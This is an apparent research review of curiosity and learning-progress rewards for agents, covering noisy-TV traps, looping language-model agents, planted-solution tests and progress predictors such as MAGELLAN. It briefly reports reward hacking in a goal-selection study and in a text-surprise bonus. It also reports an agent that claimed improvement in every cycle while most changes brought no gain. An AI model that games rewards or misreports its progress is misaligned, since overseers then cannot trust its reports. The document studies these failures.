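*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose only goal is to explore its world. Orseau proved that in deterministic worlds, and for certain planning horizons, this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected success from each point onwards approaches the best any agent could achieve. In a random world, the agent may mistake noise for information and, as Orseau told Muehlhauser, stare forever at a television showing static.

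The 2011 agent seeks observations that it considers improbable, so it shares the weakness of other agents that seek surprise. This weakness doesn't show in a deterministic world, where an observation can seem improbable only if the agent is uncertain about how the world works.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with information gain. In the form that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) use in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the reward is

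reward = entropy of beliefs before the observation − entropy of beliefs after it

If an agent is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty and penalized equally for increasing it, its rewards add up to its initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. The lifetime total therefore cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, if that is finite, and the agent gains no net reward by becoming confused and then recovering. Rewards for gains minus losses in competence cancel in the same way.

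Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The second result shows how seeking knowledge differs from seeking accurate predictions, since an agent designed only to predict well could jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing forever. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that the new agent would probably not stay with one source of information for too long but would leave, explore elsewhere and come back. This behavior would protect directly against fixation, but Orseau was giving his impression rather than reporting a proven result.

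These results apply to a perfect Bayesian reasoner whose list of possible worlds includes the true one. Orseau and colleagues are most interested in the list of every random world that a computer could simulate, which is far more than any program can consider. Even a six-by-six grid with only two kinds of cell has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to list in memory, according to Aslanides and colleagues. Their agents use a more compact representation and look only a limited number of steps ahead.

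*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a test of such approximate agents in a small grid world, where a cell next to the starting point produced random observations. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it and explored normally. This confirms the difference in a running program, but the program had exact beliefs about a tiny world and didn't use a neural network. The theorems also don't guarantee that what an agent learns is useful, since an agent that seeks all information about its world also seeks every number in the phone directory.

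### Three ways to limit the damage

One defence is to measure progress on held-out tests, which the agent neither chooses nor trains on. If the tests contain no encrypted streams and no directory entries, the agent earns nothing for learning either. The designer must supply the tests, because if the agent held back part of its own experience instead, half of an encrypted stream could end up in the test, and the key would decrypt that half too. But an open-ended agent would then earn nothing for discoveries the designer didn't think to test. Held-out tests also don't prevent the agent from failing deliberately if the reward counts falling scores as progress.

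Limiting the total intrinsic reward is cruder but requires no judgement about content. A limit for each activity fails if the agent can always start another, such as a new device or a new variation. A daily limit across all activities works better. Suppose useful learning earns 60 bits a day, the encryption device earns a million, and the limit is 100. The device still earns more, but less than twice as much instead of nearly 17,000 times as much. If intrinsic reward has a weight of β, the limit also ensures that an ideal agent never gives up more than β × 100 points of task reward a day for the sake of progress. But once the agent reaches the limit, progress reward no longer guides its behaviour for the rest of the day.

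Zhang and colleagues instead use a language model to judge which tasks are worth learning. They argue that any formula for interestingness encourages behaviour that satisfies the formula but misses its purpose, whereas language models have learned from text what humans find interesting. Their scheduler first weights each task by absolute learning progress. It then gives the model examples of interesting choices and a summary of what the agent can already do, asks which tasks are interesting, and multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001. If all the learnable Crafter tasks show equal progress, this raises the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14% to 99.4%.

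The judgement affects only which tasks the agent practises, so the policy gets no reward for a favourable judgement. The Crafter result is weaker evidence that the judge can identify valuable tasks, since the researchers decided which 15 tasks were interesting and made the boring ones easy to recognise.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that an artificial agent may need different things to learn from than a person does, because they have different knowledge and learn in different ways. A language model also has no special insight into what it could still learn itself, let alone what another network could. A better language model would not necessarily solve this problem, because the missing information is about the learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber would rather have agents estimate their own potential for progress, which could also lead the agents into areas that people have not explored.

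In Crafter, for example, making advanced items often requires completing simpler tasks several times, so collecting several pieces of wood could be useful practice even though it is on the boring list. If the judge wrongly dismissed such a task, the agent would choose it about once in 15,000 attempts and might never discover the mistake. A multiplier of 0.1 would raise that to once in 240, but the 90 boring tasks would then take up more than a third of the agent's practice.

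## How do language-model agents get stuck?

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model a text called the context, which contains the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with reasoning and usually a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), the loop continues until the agent completes the task or reaches a limit.

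The model's weights usually stay fixed during a run, so the agent can learn only from its context. It also receives no intrinsic reward as it works, so it lacks both the reward that draws a surprise-seeking learner to random noise such as TV static and the drop in reward that such a learner gets when it repeats itself. Its next action depends on habits from training and on the text in its context. Most of its known failures involve too much repetition and too little response to anything new.

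### Looping and giving up

Government AI institutes from several countries compared two openly available models, labelled Model E and Model F, on hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The exercises came from Intercode (79 tasks) and the much harder Cybench (40 tasks). Each model had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

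The evaluators counted an attempt as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments on three or more turns in a row. They counted its reasoning as stagnant if two consecutive reasoning steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Applied to words, Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. Two steps of 20 different words each would need to share at least 18 of them to exceed 75%.

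| Behaviour | Model E (%) | Model F (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive action, all attempts | 28.9 | 12.4 |
| Stagnant reasoning, all attempts | 55.3 | 3.6 |
| Giving up, failed attempts | under 10 | about 40 |
| Reaching the token limit, failed Cybench attempts | about 81 | 19 |

Model E tended to persist with a plan after it had failed, while Model F tended to quit. In one stagnant attempt, the agent wrote twice, in the same words, that it was giving up because the system did not respond, but the attempt continued.

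Model E nevertheless solved more tasks. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, it succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, against 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F. Its persistence probably does not explain the lead, because doubling its token limit added almost no successes. Starting again looks more promising than continuing, because a fresh attempt often worked where an earlier one had failed. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others (45 for Model F).

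Some of the agents' difficulties came from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An agent that kept trying to download a file without internet access was pursuing an impossible goal, but Seah and colleagues judged that it could still have solved such tasks another way.

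### Choosing the same goal again

The evaluators set the goal in the hacking exercises, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let language models choose their own. The models played a text version of the alchemy game that 175 university students had played in the study of latent learning progress. Each model played it 50 times, picking a potion and guessing its recipe on each trial. A surprise test on all six potions followed.

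| Player | Picked the same potion again (%) | Correct while learning (%) | Correct at test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 70 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 87 | 22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94 | 68 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 7 | 16 |
| Centaur | 35 | 26 | 17 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did well during the learning phase because they typically found one recipe and kept making it. Their median test score was 17%, which a player who knew only one of the six recipes would get. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. But the models received only a message that a correct recipe had worked, so in the terms used earlier they were idling on a mastered activity.

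Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices just as often but almost always failed. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate during learning rose to 45%, but it still picked the same goal again 96% of the time. A scheduler guided by competence progress would not have favoured the potion that either kind of player was stuck on.

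Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, instead switched potions more often than people did, yet its test score also corresponds to about one recipe. It may simply be worse at working out recipes, but its result shows that frequent switching does not guarantee learning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear exception. It repeated goals about as often as people did and learned nearly every recipe. When asked to reason step by step, it explored more, repeating a goal only 30% of the time, and made no mistakes on the six potions at test. The same request raised GPT-5's success during learning to 99%, but mostly by helping it find its single recipe sooner. It repeated its goal 98% of the time and scored only 32% at test.

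In a follow-up, the newer GPT-5.4 played the students' version of the game through a web page. It picked the same potion again 84% of the time and tended to repeat the same ingredients whether or not they had worked. It was correct on 27% of learning trials and 18% of test trials. This shows that a newer model can still get stuck, but not that it was worse than GPT-5, because the interface and reasoning setting had also changed.

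An agent that invents its own tasks can repeat itself because of poor records. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, files to read and write and let it decide what to do. When prompted to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files. If it failed to record a completed task, it was liable to propose the same one in its next run. Without assigned tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Its tasks were most varied when Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to store each task with its actions and outcome. They give no rates, so it is unclear how much of the repetition better records would prevent.

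### Planted solutions

A stuck agent may come across information that would get it unstuck. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such information by planting complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software bugs), they put the solution in a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution.

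A solution counted as discovered once it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used once the agent referred to it in a command. The ranges cover three models.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent discovered the solution (%) | Runs in which it used the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6.3 |

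An agent counts as having discovered a solution if the solution's file name appears in a directory listing. This low bar might explain why agents ignored some solutions, but not the AppWorld result, where the documentation was explicit. An agent might also have good reasons to leave a solution alone, such as suspecting a trap or regarding it as cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning of two agents in the runs where they ignored a solution. According to this classification, the agents never expressed suspicion, and they stated a preference for working independently in at most 5% of these runs. Usually they did not mention the solution in their reasoning at all. For one of the agents, gpt-oss-120b, this was true of 50% of the ignored solutions in Terminal-Bench and 97% in SWE-Bench. The method could not detect reasons the agents did not state.

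When gpt-oss-120b discovered the file, a prompt to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53% of Terminal-Bench runs, and its success rate from 56% to 60%. An instruction to find and run the file raised use to 95%, so the agent was able to use the solution.

Ignoring the unexpected is the opposite of chasing noise. A surprise-seeking agent would stop to examine the file, but it would also stop for every random log entry. An agent that ignores both will get past a noisy TV but miss evidence that its plan is failing or that a better one exists. Rewarding learning progress instead of surprise would not help if the agent never investigated unexpected information. The experiment contained no noise, so it does not show whether these agents would ignore random output as readily as they ignored solutions.

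Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. In training examples, tool results nearly always fit the plan, so a model learns to look up what it expects to need. Three attempts to train agents to respond to unexpected results failed. Changing the agents' set-up had more effect. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of planted solutions in Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. A prompt telling it to explore and to investigate every file it found increased use from 23% to 37%, and raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40% to 44.5%. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solutions they discovered, although they solved more tasks.

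### Repetition and drift in long runs

Long runs also cause problems because the context eventually grows too large and the program has to shorten it, usually by having the model summarise older steps. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects repetition. It defines a loop as a repeat of any earlier tool call with the same arguments and the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the history was summarised whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

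Lost records account for much of the increase. The researchers took 300 histories from these runs and deleted the agent's most recent completed call from a copy of each. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record in place and 48.8% without it. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, so keeping the record is not enough to prevent repetition.

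Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks may cause both the looping and the failure, so these figures do not measure how many tasks the agents would solve if they stopped looping.

An agent can also fixate on one approach without repeating itself exactly. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents that test computer security, describes an older system that spent about six cycles trying variations of a single way to gain higher privileges on a machine. Newer agents succeeded in every trial on the study's main targets, but some stalled on a longer target. This small sample suggests that better models may still stall, but on harder tasks.

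Drift is harder to notice because the agent keeps producing new work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that ran for six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent judged its own work by a standard that rewarded analysis, and it approved every cycle it evaluated while real-world results stagnated. Its behaviour changed after a separate program began to judge the results.

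Park and Choi then ran a controlled test in which simulated users, hidden from the agent, determined whether each change was an improvement. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no gain or made things worse. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, later changes wiped out 19% of its best result. A separate language-model judge read the work, the changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the results worse. On another task, where the judge could verify success from the work itself, it approved no false improvements.

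The test was a pilot with one agent, but it shows a kind of fixation that a search for repeated actions would miss. Each cycle differs from the one before, and the agent reports progress in each one, so a boredom signal based on those reports would never trigger.

### Limits, detectors and changes of plan

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of steps, which common agent-building software already provides. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a limit such as 50 steps, along with one detector for repeats of the same tool call within a recent window and another for an agent state that stays unchanged for a set number of steps. The program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and any change in the arguments resets the count. Every condition included this detector, so the study does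 not measure its effect.

Chen and colleagues did measure several remedies, using Qwen3-8B with summaries on 300 CodeGym tasks.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Block exact duplicates | 46.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Ask the agent to reflect when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Train on the agent's own loops | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |

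The blocker refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result instead. The agent still proposed repeating a call in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the blocker. Reflection made little difference either.

The training method, DeLoop, uses each looping call as a bad example and the agent's first call that breaks the loop as a good one. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the good call more likely in that situation. It needs no information about whether the agent solved the task. Including the bad calls matters, because training the model only to imitate the good ones left loops in 37.7% of runs.

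DeLoop nearly eliminated loops in Qwen3-8B but barely changed the number of tasks it solved, so for this model the loops mainly wasted time. Larger models gained more, with success rising from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. In two of four other environments, however, a version of DeLoop trained on more varied tasks reduced loops, but success fell slightly from an already low level.

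The training may also have taught the agent to finish earlier. Looping runs took 10.5 more steps than loop-free ones, which implies that the untrained agent averaged about nine steps when it did not loop. The trained agent averaged fewer than five steps over all tasks, and removing loops alone would not explain so large a drop.

Forcing an agent to vary its actions more can make it perform worse. Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls increased by about 142%, while the average score fell by 39%. Like boredom without curiosity, a higher temperature gives the agent no indication of which actions would be better.

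### Do these amount to boredom signals?

A step limit ends productive runs as readily as stalled ones, so it is not a boredom signal. A loop detector comes closer, since a repeated call with an unchanged result usually provides no information. The traps it catches depend on what it compares. Suppose an agent keeps running a command that prints a random number. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a loop requires the same result, so these calls would not count as one, and the agent could repeat them indefinitely, as in the noisy-TV problem. A detector that compares only the calls would catch this agent, but would also interrupt one that was checking whether a long computation had finished. Neither detector would stop an agent that changed one word in its command each time.

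Detectors that examine the results of an agent's work can catch such variations. *CUDABeaver* (2026), which tests how well models repair programs for graphics processors, counts a model as stagnating when the same error persists from one attempt to the next, and as oscillating when the type of error changes at least three times within five attempts. Models tended to solve fewer tasks the more often they stagnated, but this correlation does not show that stopping them sooner would have helped.

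The nearest thing to a boredom signal is the stopping rule in *AdaPlanBench* (2026). An agent makes plans under constraints that it discovers by violating them, and the program ends the run if two turns in a row reveal no new constraint. *AdaPlanBench* reports that allowing more of these turns mainly makes runs longer without substantially improving the success rate, which supports stopping early in this setting.

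Even this rule only ends a task, whereas a boredom signal would let an open-ended agent do something else and perhaps return later. DeLoop does change the agent's preferences, but it only adds a fixed aversion to one kind of repetition. Neither method estimates how fast the agent is improving, so neither can distinguish a skill that is developing slowly from one that has stalled.

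## Can a language-model agent measure its own learning progress?

Measuring learning progress means comparing a learner with its earlier self, so the learner has to change. A deployed language model usually learns only within its context. Researchers have tried measuring progress in that kind of learning, and they have also tried letting training continue and measuring how the model's abilities change.

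### Sampling or learning?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current language-model agents explore randomly, not curiously. A model with fixed weights is a fixed function from a context to a probability distribution over the next token. Raising the temperature or generating many candidate answers changes how the agent samples from that distribution, and retrieving documents changes the context, but the function stays the same. The paper sets four conditions that an agent must meet to be called curious and proposes a test for each.

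| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond | It predicts the result of an action, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens |
| Its predictions improve through current observations | Its error on new cases falls more than that of an agent that did not receive the observations |
| It acts in order to learn | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but only while its learning signal is switched on |
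| It keeps the improvement | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |

An open-ended agent must also choose for itself what to predict. Amayuelas and colleagues offer the tests as a starting point but do not apply them to any agent.

They also discuss the obvious reply that a model's predictions often improve as its context fills with evidence, and that this is already a form of compression progress. They accept that such learning could meet the first two conditions. But it does not make the agent choose actions for what it can learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context.

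This concession weakens the argument from fixed weights. The coin learner described earlier uses one fixed formula, yet its predictions improve as it sees more flips. A fixed function of a growing history can therefore be a learning algorithm. What matters is how the agent uses its predictions and whether it keeps them.

Amayuelas and colleagues say that better prompting cannot supply the missing conditions, but their own tests could show otherwise. A program could ask a model to list competing hypotheses, run the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, and save the result to a file. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite the planted-solutions experiment as evidence that tool-using agents do not improve their predictions, but that experiment measured whether agents used information, not how well they predicted.

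An agent could meet all four conditions and still fixate. The third condition, as Amayuelas and colleagues word it, allows prediction error as a learning signal, so a qualifying agent could seek surprise and get stuck at a noisy TV.

### Three rewards from an in-context learner

Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether a model that learns only in context can supply a reward for curiosity. They first trained a sequence model to predict observations in many related environments explored at random, then froze its weights. They then trained a separate policy in new environments of the same kind, using a reward based only on the frozen model's predictions. This avoids retraining a world model after every observation.

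They compared surprise and two kinds of progress with information gain, which they treat as the ideal. The two kinds of progress are:

one-step progress = log p(observation, given the history and the observation itself) − log p(observation, given the history)

future progress = sum over later observations of [log p(later observation, given everything before it) − log p(later observation, given the same history with the current observation hidden)]

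One-step progress is the reward that the coin learner received for each flip. Future progress, their own proposal, rewards an observation for how much it helps to predict everything that follows. It extends an earlier method that used a single later observation.

The coin that is either fair or two-headed, with even odds, shows how the rewards differ. These are the average values for the first flip:

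| Reward | Bits |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.811 |
| One-step progress | 0.364 |
| Information gain | 0.311 |
| Future progress, with ten more flips to come | 0.309 |
| Future progress, with one more flip to come | 0.074 |

One-step progress is too high because it scores the model on a flip that the model has just seen. Future progress is too low because it counts only what the flip reveals about the few later flips in the episode, which is less than what it reveals about the coin. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that information gain always lies between the two averages if the result of an action does not depend on what earlier actions did to the world. Coin flips and many scientific experiments meet this requirement.

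With enough later observations, future progress approaches information gain. One-step progress approaches it only as the agent runs out of things to learn and both measures fall to zero.

### When actions change the world

In most environments, actions do affect what an agent sees next, as when it opens a door to a different room. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such environments, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions always equals information gain on average. For any such reward, they construct two environments where the average reward is the same but information gain differs, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

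The agent can't compute one-step progress from the model's predictions in these environments. It would have to predict its latest observation again from the state that preceded it, using beliefs that already include that observation. But the model always predicts from the end of its context, where the state has already changed. If the state doesn't affect the observation, the agent can instead have the model predict the result of repeating the action.

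Future progress remains computable, but it gains an extra term:

average future progress = information gain + state information − residual

State information is how much the current observation helps to predict the next one even if the agent already knows exactly how the world works. The residual is what the current observation would still reveal about how the world works if the agent already knew every later observation. With enough later observations, the residual disappears but the state information remains.

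State information can recreate the noisy TV problem. Suppose a television has eight channels, and an agent that already knows how it works can either jump to a random channel or wait, which leaves the picture unchanged. If the agent jumps and then waits, seeing the new picture turns its prediction of the next observation from a one-in-eight guess into a certainty, a gain of three bits. By alternating the two actions, the agent earns three bits every two steps forever without learning anything new about how the television works. A surprise-seeking agent would earn three bits at every step by jumping constantly, so rewarding future progress instead halves the reward but does not make it fade.

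Scoring only observations far in the future would reduce this term. But eliminating it in general would require both the gap and the number of later observations to grow without limit, and sequence models are poor at predicting across long stretches of missing observations.

The theorem rules out a perfect match in every environment, but it still allows a reward that works well enough in a particular one. Elmoznino and colleagues ran all their experiments in settings where actions do not affect later results, so how much the error matters in practice is unknown.

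### Tests with and without noise

In one experiment, the policy had 26 steps in which to choose where to measure an unknown surface. The area was divided like a chessboard into 64 tiles. Measurements were almost exact on half the tiles, while on the others the noise had five times the variance of the surface. A measurement on a noisy tile gives at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/5), or 0.13 bits, of information about the surface.

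The policy trained on surprise collected data that led to worse predictions of the surface than randomly chosen measurements did. Its data became less useful during training even as its reward rose. Policies trained on either form of progress did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final predictions.

The second experiment used the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 279,936 possible codes and eight guesses. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as training for the task, because each reply depends only on the guess and the code, so any surprising reply gives information about the code. In a noisy version, the game secretly chose a colour that was not in the code and replaced it with a random colour wherever the policy guessed it. The surprise-seeking policy then did worse than random guessing, while both progress rewards still worked well. Results were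 similar in a game about the effects of potions on stones, where the future-progress reward scored highest under noise.

These experiments show that a frozen model can support a useful curiosity reward, but the conditions were favourable because the model had trained on the same kind of environment, including its noise. Even then, a policy that explores well produces histories unlike the random ones in the training data, which can make the model's predictions less reliable. General-purpose language models are often poorly calibrated even without this mismatch.

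The episodes were also short. An agent that ran for weeks would outgrow its context, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that predictions improve less and less as a context grows. They suggest that such an agent may need occasional weight updates. Their rewards depend on the whole episode, so an agent that runs continuously, without separate episodes, would have to approximate them.

### Hypotheses written in text

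An agent can also keep what it learns as written hypotheses. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a text game where water makes seeds grow and animals need grown plants. One language model predicts the result of each action using the current hypotheses, and another proposes revisions to them. A small neural network explores the game to find results that the first model predicts badly. Only the explorer's weights change. The model predicted every type of event better with hypotheses of this kind than without any.

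The team tried prediction error as the explorer's reward, as well as absolute learning progress:

reward = |log p(result, given the previous hypotheses) − log p(result, given the current hypotheses)|

Amayuelas and colleagues cite the system as an example that meets their four conditions. They report that prediction error worked best and that a learning-progress version did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

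The design helps to explain why. The program considers five revisions in each round. If it rejects them all, measured progress is zero for every event, including those the model still predicts badly. If it accepts one, the new wording can shift the probability of many results up or down, and every shift counts as progress because the measure uses absolute values. The program also sometimes accepts worse hypotheses to avoid getting stuck. A revision that lowers the total log-probability by one has a 37% chance of acceptance.

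Prediction error gives a steadier signal, and the game as described has no noisy TV to keep that error high when there is nothing to learn. The result therefore does not show which reward would work better in a noisy world.

Levy and colleagues also designed a version that averages progress within six types of event, such as growing a plant. Averaging makes the estimates steadier, much as dividing experience into regions did for the early robots, but here people defined the types.

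Scripted explorers gave another reason to reward learning progress. An explorer that always produced the hardest events did not lead to strong predictions. One that moved gradually from easy events to hard ones did about as well as one that matched the mix of events in the final test. Rewarding prediction error favours hard events, while a reliable progress reward should produce something closer to the gradual sequence.

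### Predicting success on untried goals

If training continues after deployment, the model's weights can change. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) let a model choose 1,000 practice problems related to its target tasks from a pool of about 265,000, then trained it on them. The peak score of the small model Qwen3-8B on a set of programming problems rose from 13.7% to 29.3%, compared with 22.7% after practice on randomly chosen problems. But the model chose the problems for their relevance and variety before training began, so the main method does not measure learning progress.

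The language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) measures its own learning progress. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on thousands of goals described in text. With so many goals, the agent rarely tries any one of them often enough to estimate its success rate. Testing each of 25,000 goals once every 1,000 episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the training.

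MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to predict whether the agent will succeed. The predictor reads the goal and a description of the scene, then outputs a probability of success. It learns from the results of the last 5,000 episodes. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, a success on one raises its estimate for others. The program also stores old versions of the predictor, which gives

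absolute learning progress = |current prediction of success − old version's prediction|

The agent chooses goals in proportion to this value, except for a random share that falls from 100% to 20%.

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent can pick up objects, water seeds and feed animals. To grow a lion, the agent must grow a plant, feed it to a herbivore and then feed the herbivore to the lion. Of the 25,000 training goals, 80% were impossible, often because the scene lacked something they required. Another 16% required only picking something up, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

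The experiments compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with two other ways of tracking progress. One kept a record for each goal, and the other kept a record for each of five expert-defined groups, including one that contained all the impossible goals. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a 90% success rate on every type of possible goal, averaged over eight runs.

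Learning was faster with the expert groups, mainly because the methods explored differently. Even after the share of choices made at random has fallen to 20%, MAGELLAN spends 16% of its episodes on impossible goals. Its random choices pick a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes, while a method that chooses randomly among five groups does so once in 25.

The predictor also worked on goals absent from training. The table gives the average difference between predicted and actual success rates during training.

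| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it always predicts failure. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN overestimated its agent's success on new carnivore goals.

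In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. MAGELLAN kept up with the method that used expert-defined goal groups when the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, because it could generalise from that progress to similar new goals. It was slower to find the next learnable goals when the agent had stopped improving on everything, since there was no progress to generalise from.

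The predictor had to learn which goals belong together. When the researchers kept its language model frozen and trained only a small network on top, the agent did not get beyond growing plants. After full training, the predictor grouped impossible goals by what was missing, such as water. This grouping is more useful than a record of failures because it lets the agent recognise an impossible goal before trying it. However, it could also lead the agent to overlook a learnable goal that resembles impossible ones. At the end of one run, the predictor still placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones, so the agent would probably find them only by random choice.

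Little-Zoo is deterministic, so the experiment had no goals decided by luck. A predictor that averages over many similar goals should reduce the false progress that chance produces, but nobody has tested this. The agent used a small language model with 248 million weights. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Surprise at the model's own text

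Some methods described as curiosity do not measure what an agent learns about its environment. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train a model on mathematics problems and give it a bonus for writing answers that it considers improbable:

bonus = average over tokens of −log p(token, given the problem and the text so far)

This bonus rewards the model for surprise at its own output. Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus shows only whether the model is producing varied text. It also lets the model create its own noisy TV. A model that wrote random digits would give each one a probability of about one tenth and earn about 3.3 bits per digit, no matter how many it had already written.

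Dai and colleagues recognise that such a bonus invites reward hacking, so they limit it:

total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × bonus)

The constant α scales the bonus, and κ caps it relative to the task reward. With κ at 3 and ω at 1, the bonus could add at most a third of a point to a correct answer worth 1 point. A wrong answer worth −1 could rise no higher than −2/3, so strange wording could not earn it a positive reward. The weight ω also falls during training.

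The bonus improved the average score only when its weight fell during training. On four sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 48.2% both without the bonus and with a constant weight. The average rose to 48.7% when the weight fell steadily and to 50.6% when it stayed high early on and then dropped abruptly. The bonus therefore helped by temporarily encouraging unusual answers. Because its schedule depends on training time and not on what the model has learned, an agent cannot use the bonus to tell when it has learned all it can from a particular activity.

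They also tested a bonus based on disagreement among several estimates of future reward, each trained on a different sample of the model's attempts. Disagreement fell during training, as it should when experience removes uncertainty. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. This signal is closer to learning progress, but it reflects how well the model can predict its reward rather than how well it understands its environment.

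### Tasks solved half the time

Many training programs for language models choose tasks by how often the model currently solves them. *BOTS* (2025) estimates the model's current probability of success on each task. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to predict their own success and uses the predictions to select training data. Neither a success rate nor a prediction of one measures progress, but there is a practical reason to prefer tasks with success rates near 50%.

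Common training methods such as GRPO have the model attempt each task several times, then reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the method has nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts, a task the model solves half the time gives mixed results 99% of the time, while a task it solves 1% of the time does so only 8% of the time. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore waste the fewest attempts.

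Mixed results are necessary for this kind of learning, but they do not show that it is happening. Suppose the task is to guess a coin flip, with a new flip for each attempt. Most groups contain both correct and incorrect guesses, so training keeps changing the model's weights. But the correct guesses have nothing in common, so the changes point in random directions and tend to cancel out. In a learnable task that also starts with a 50% success rate, the successful attempts share something that works, so the changes add up. Only the change in success rate over time distinguishes the two tasks.

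A range of acceptable success rates has the same weakness. One of the baseline curricula in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* uses a range of 10% to 90%, and the coin-flip task would stay within it forever.

For an agent that also learns in context, even the change in its success rate on first attempts may be misleading. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests tracking how an agent's performance after it has had a chance to adapt to a task changes over training. This measure would detect improvement in an agent that still fails at first but needs fewer tries to solve the task. The paper leaves the idea for future work.

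### Lost skills that the training score missed

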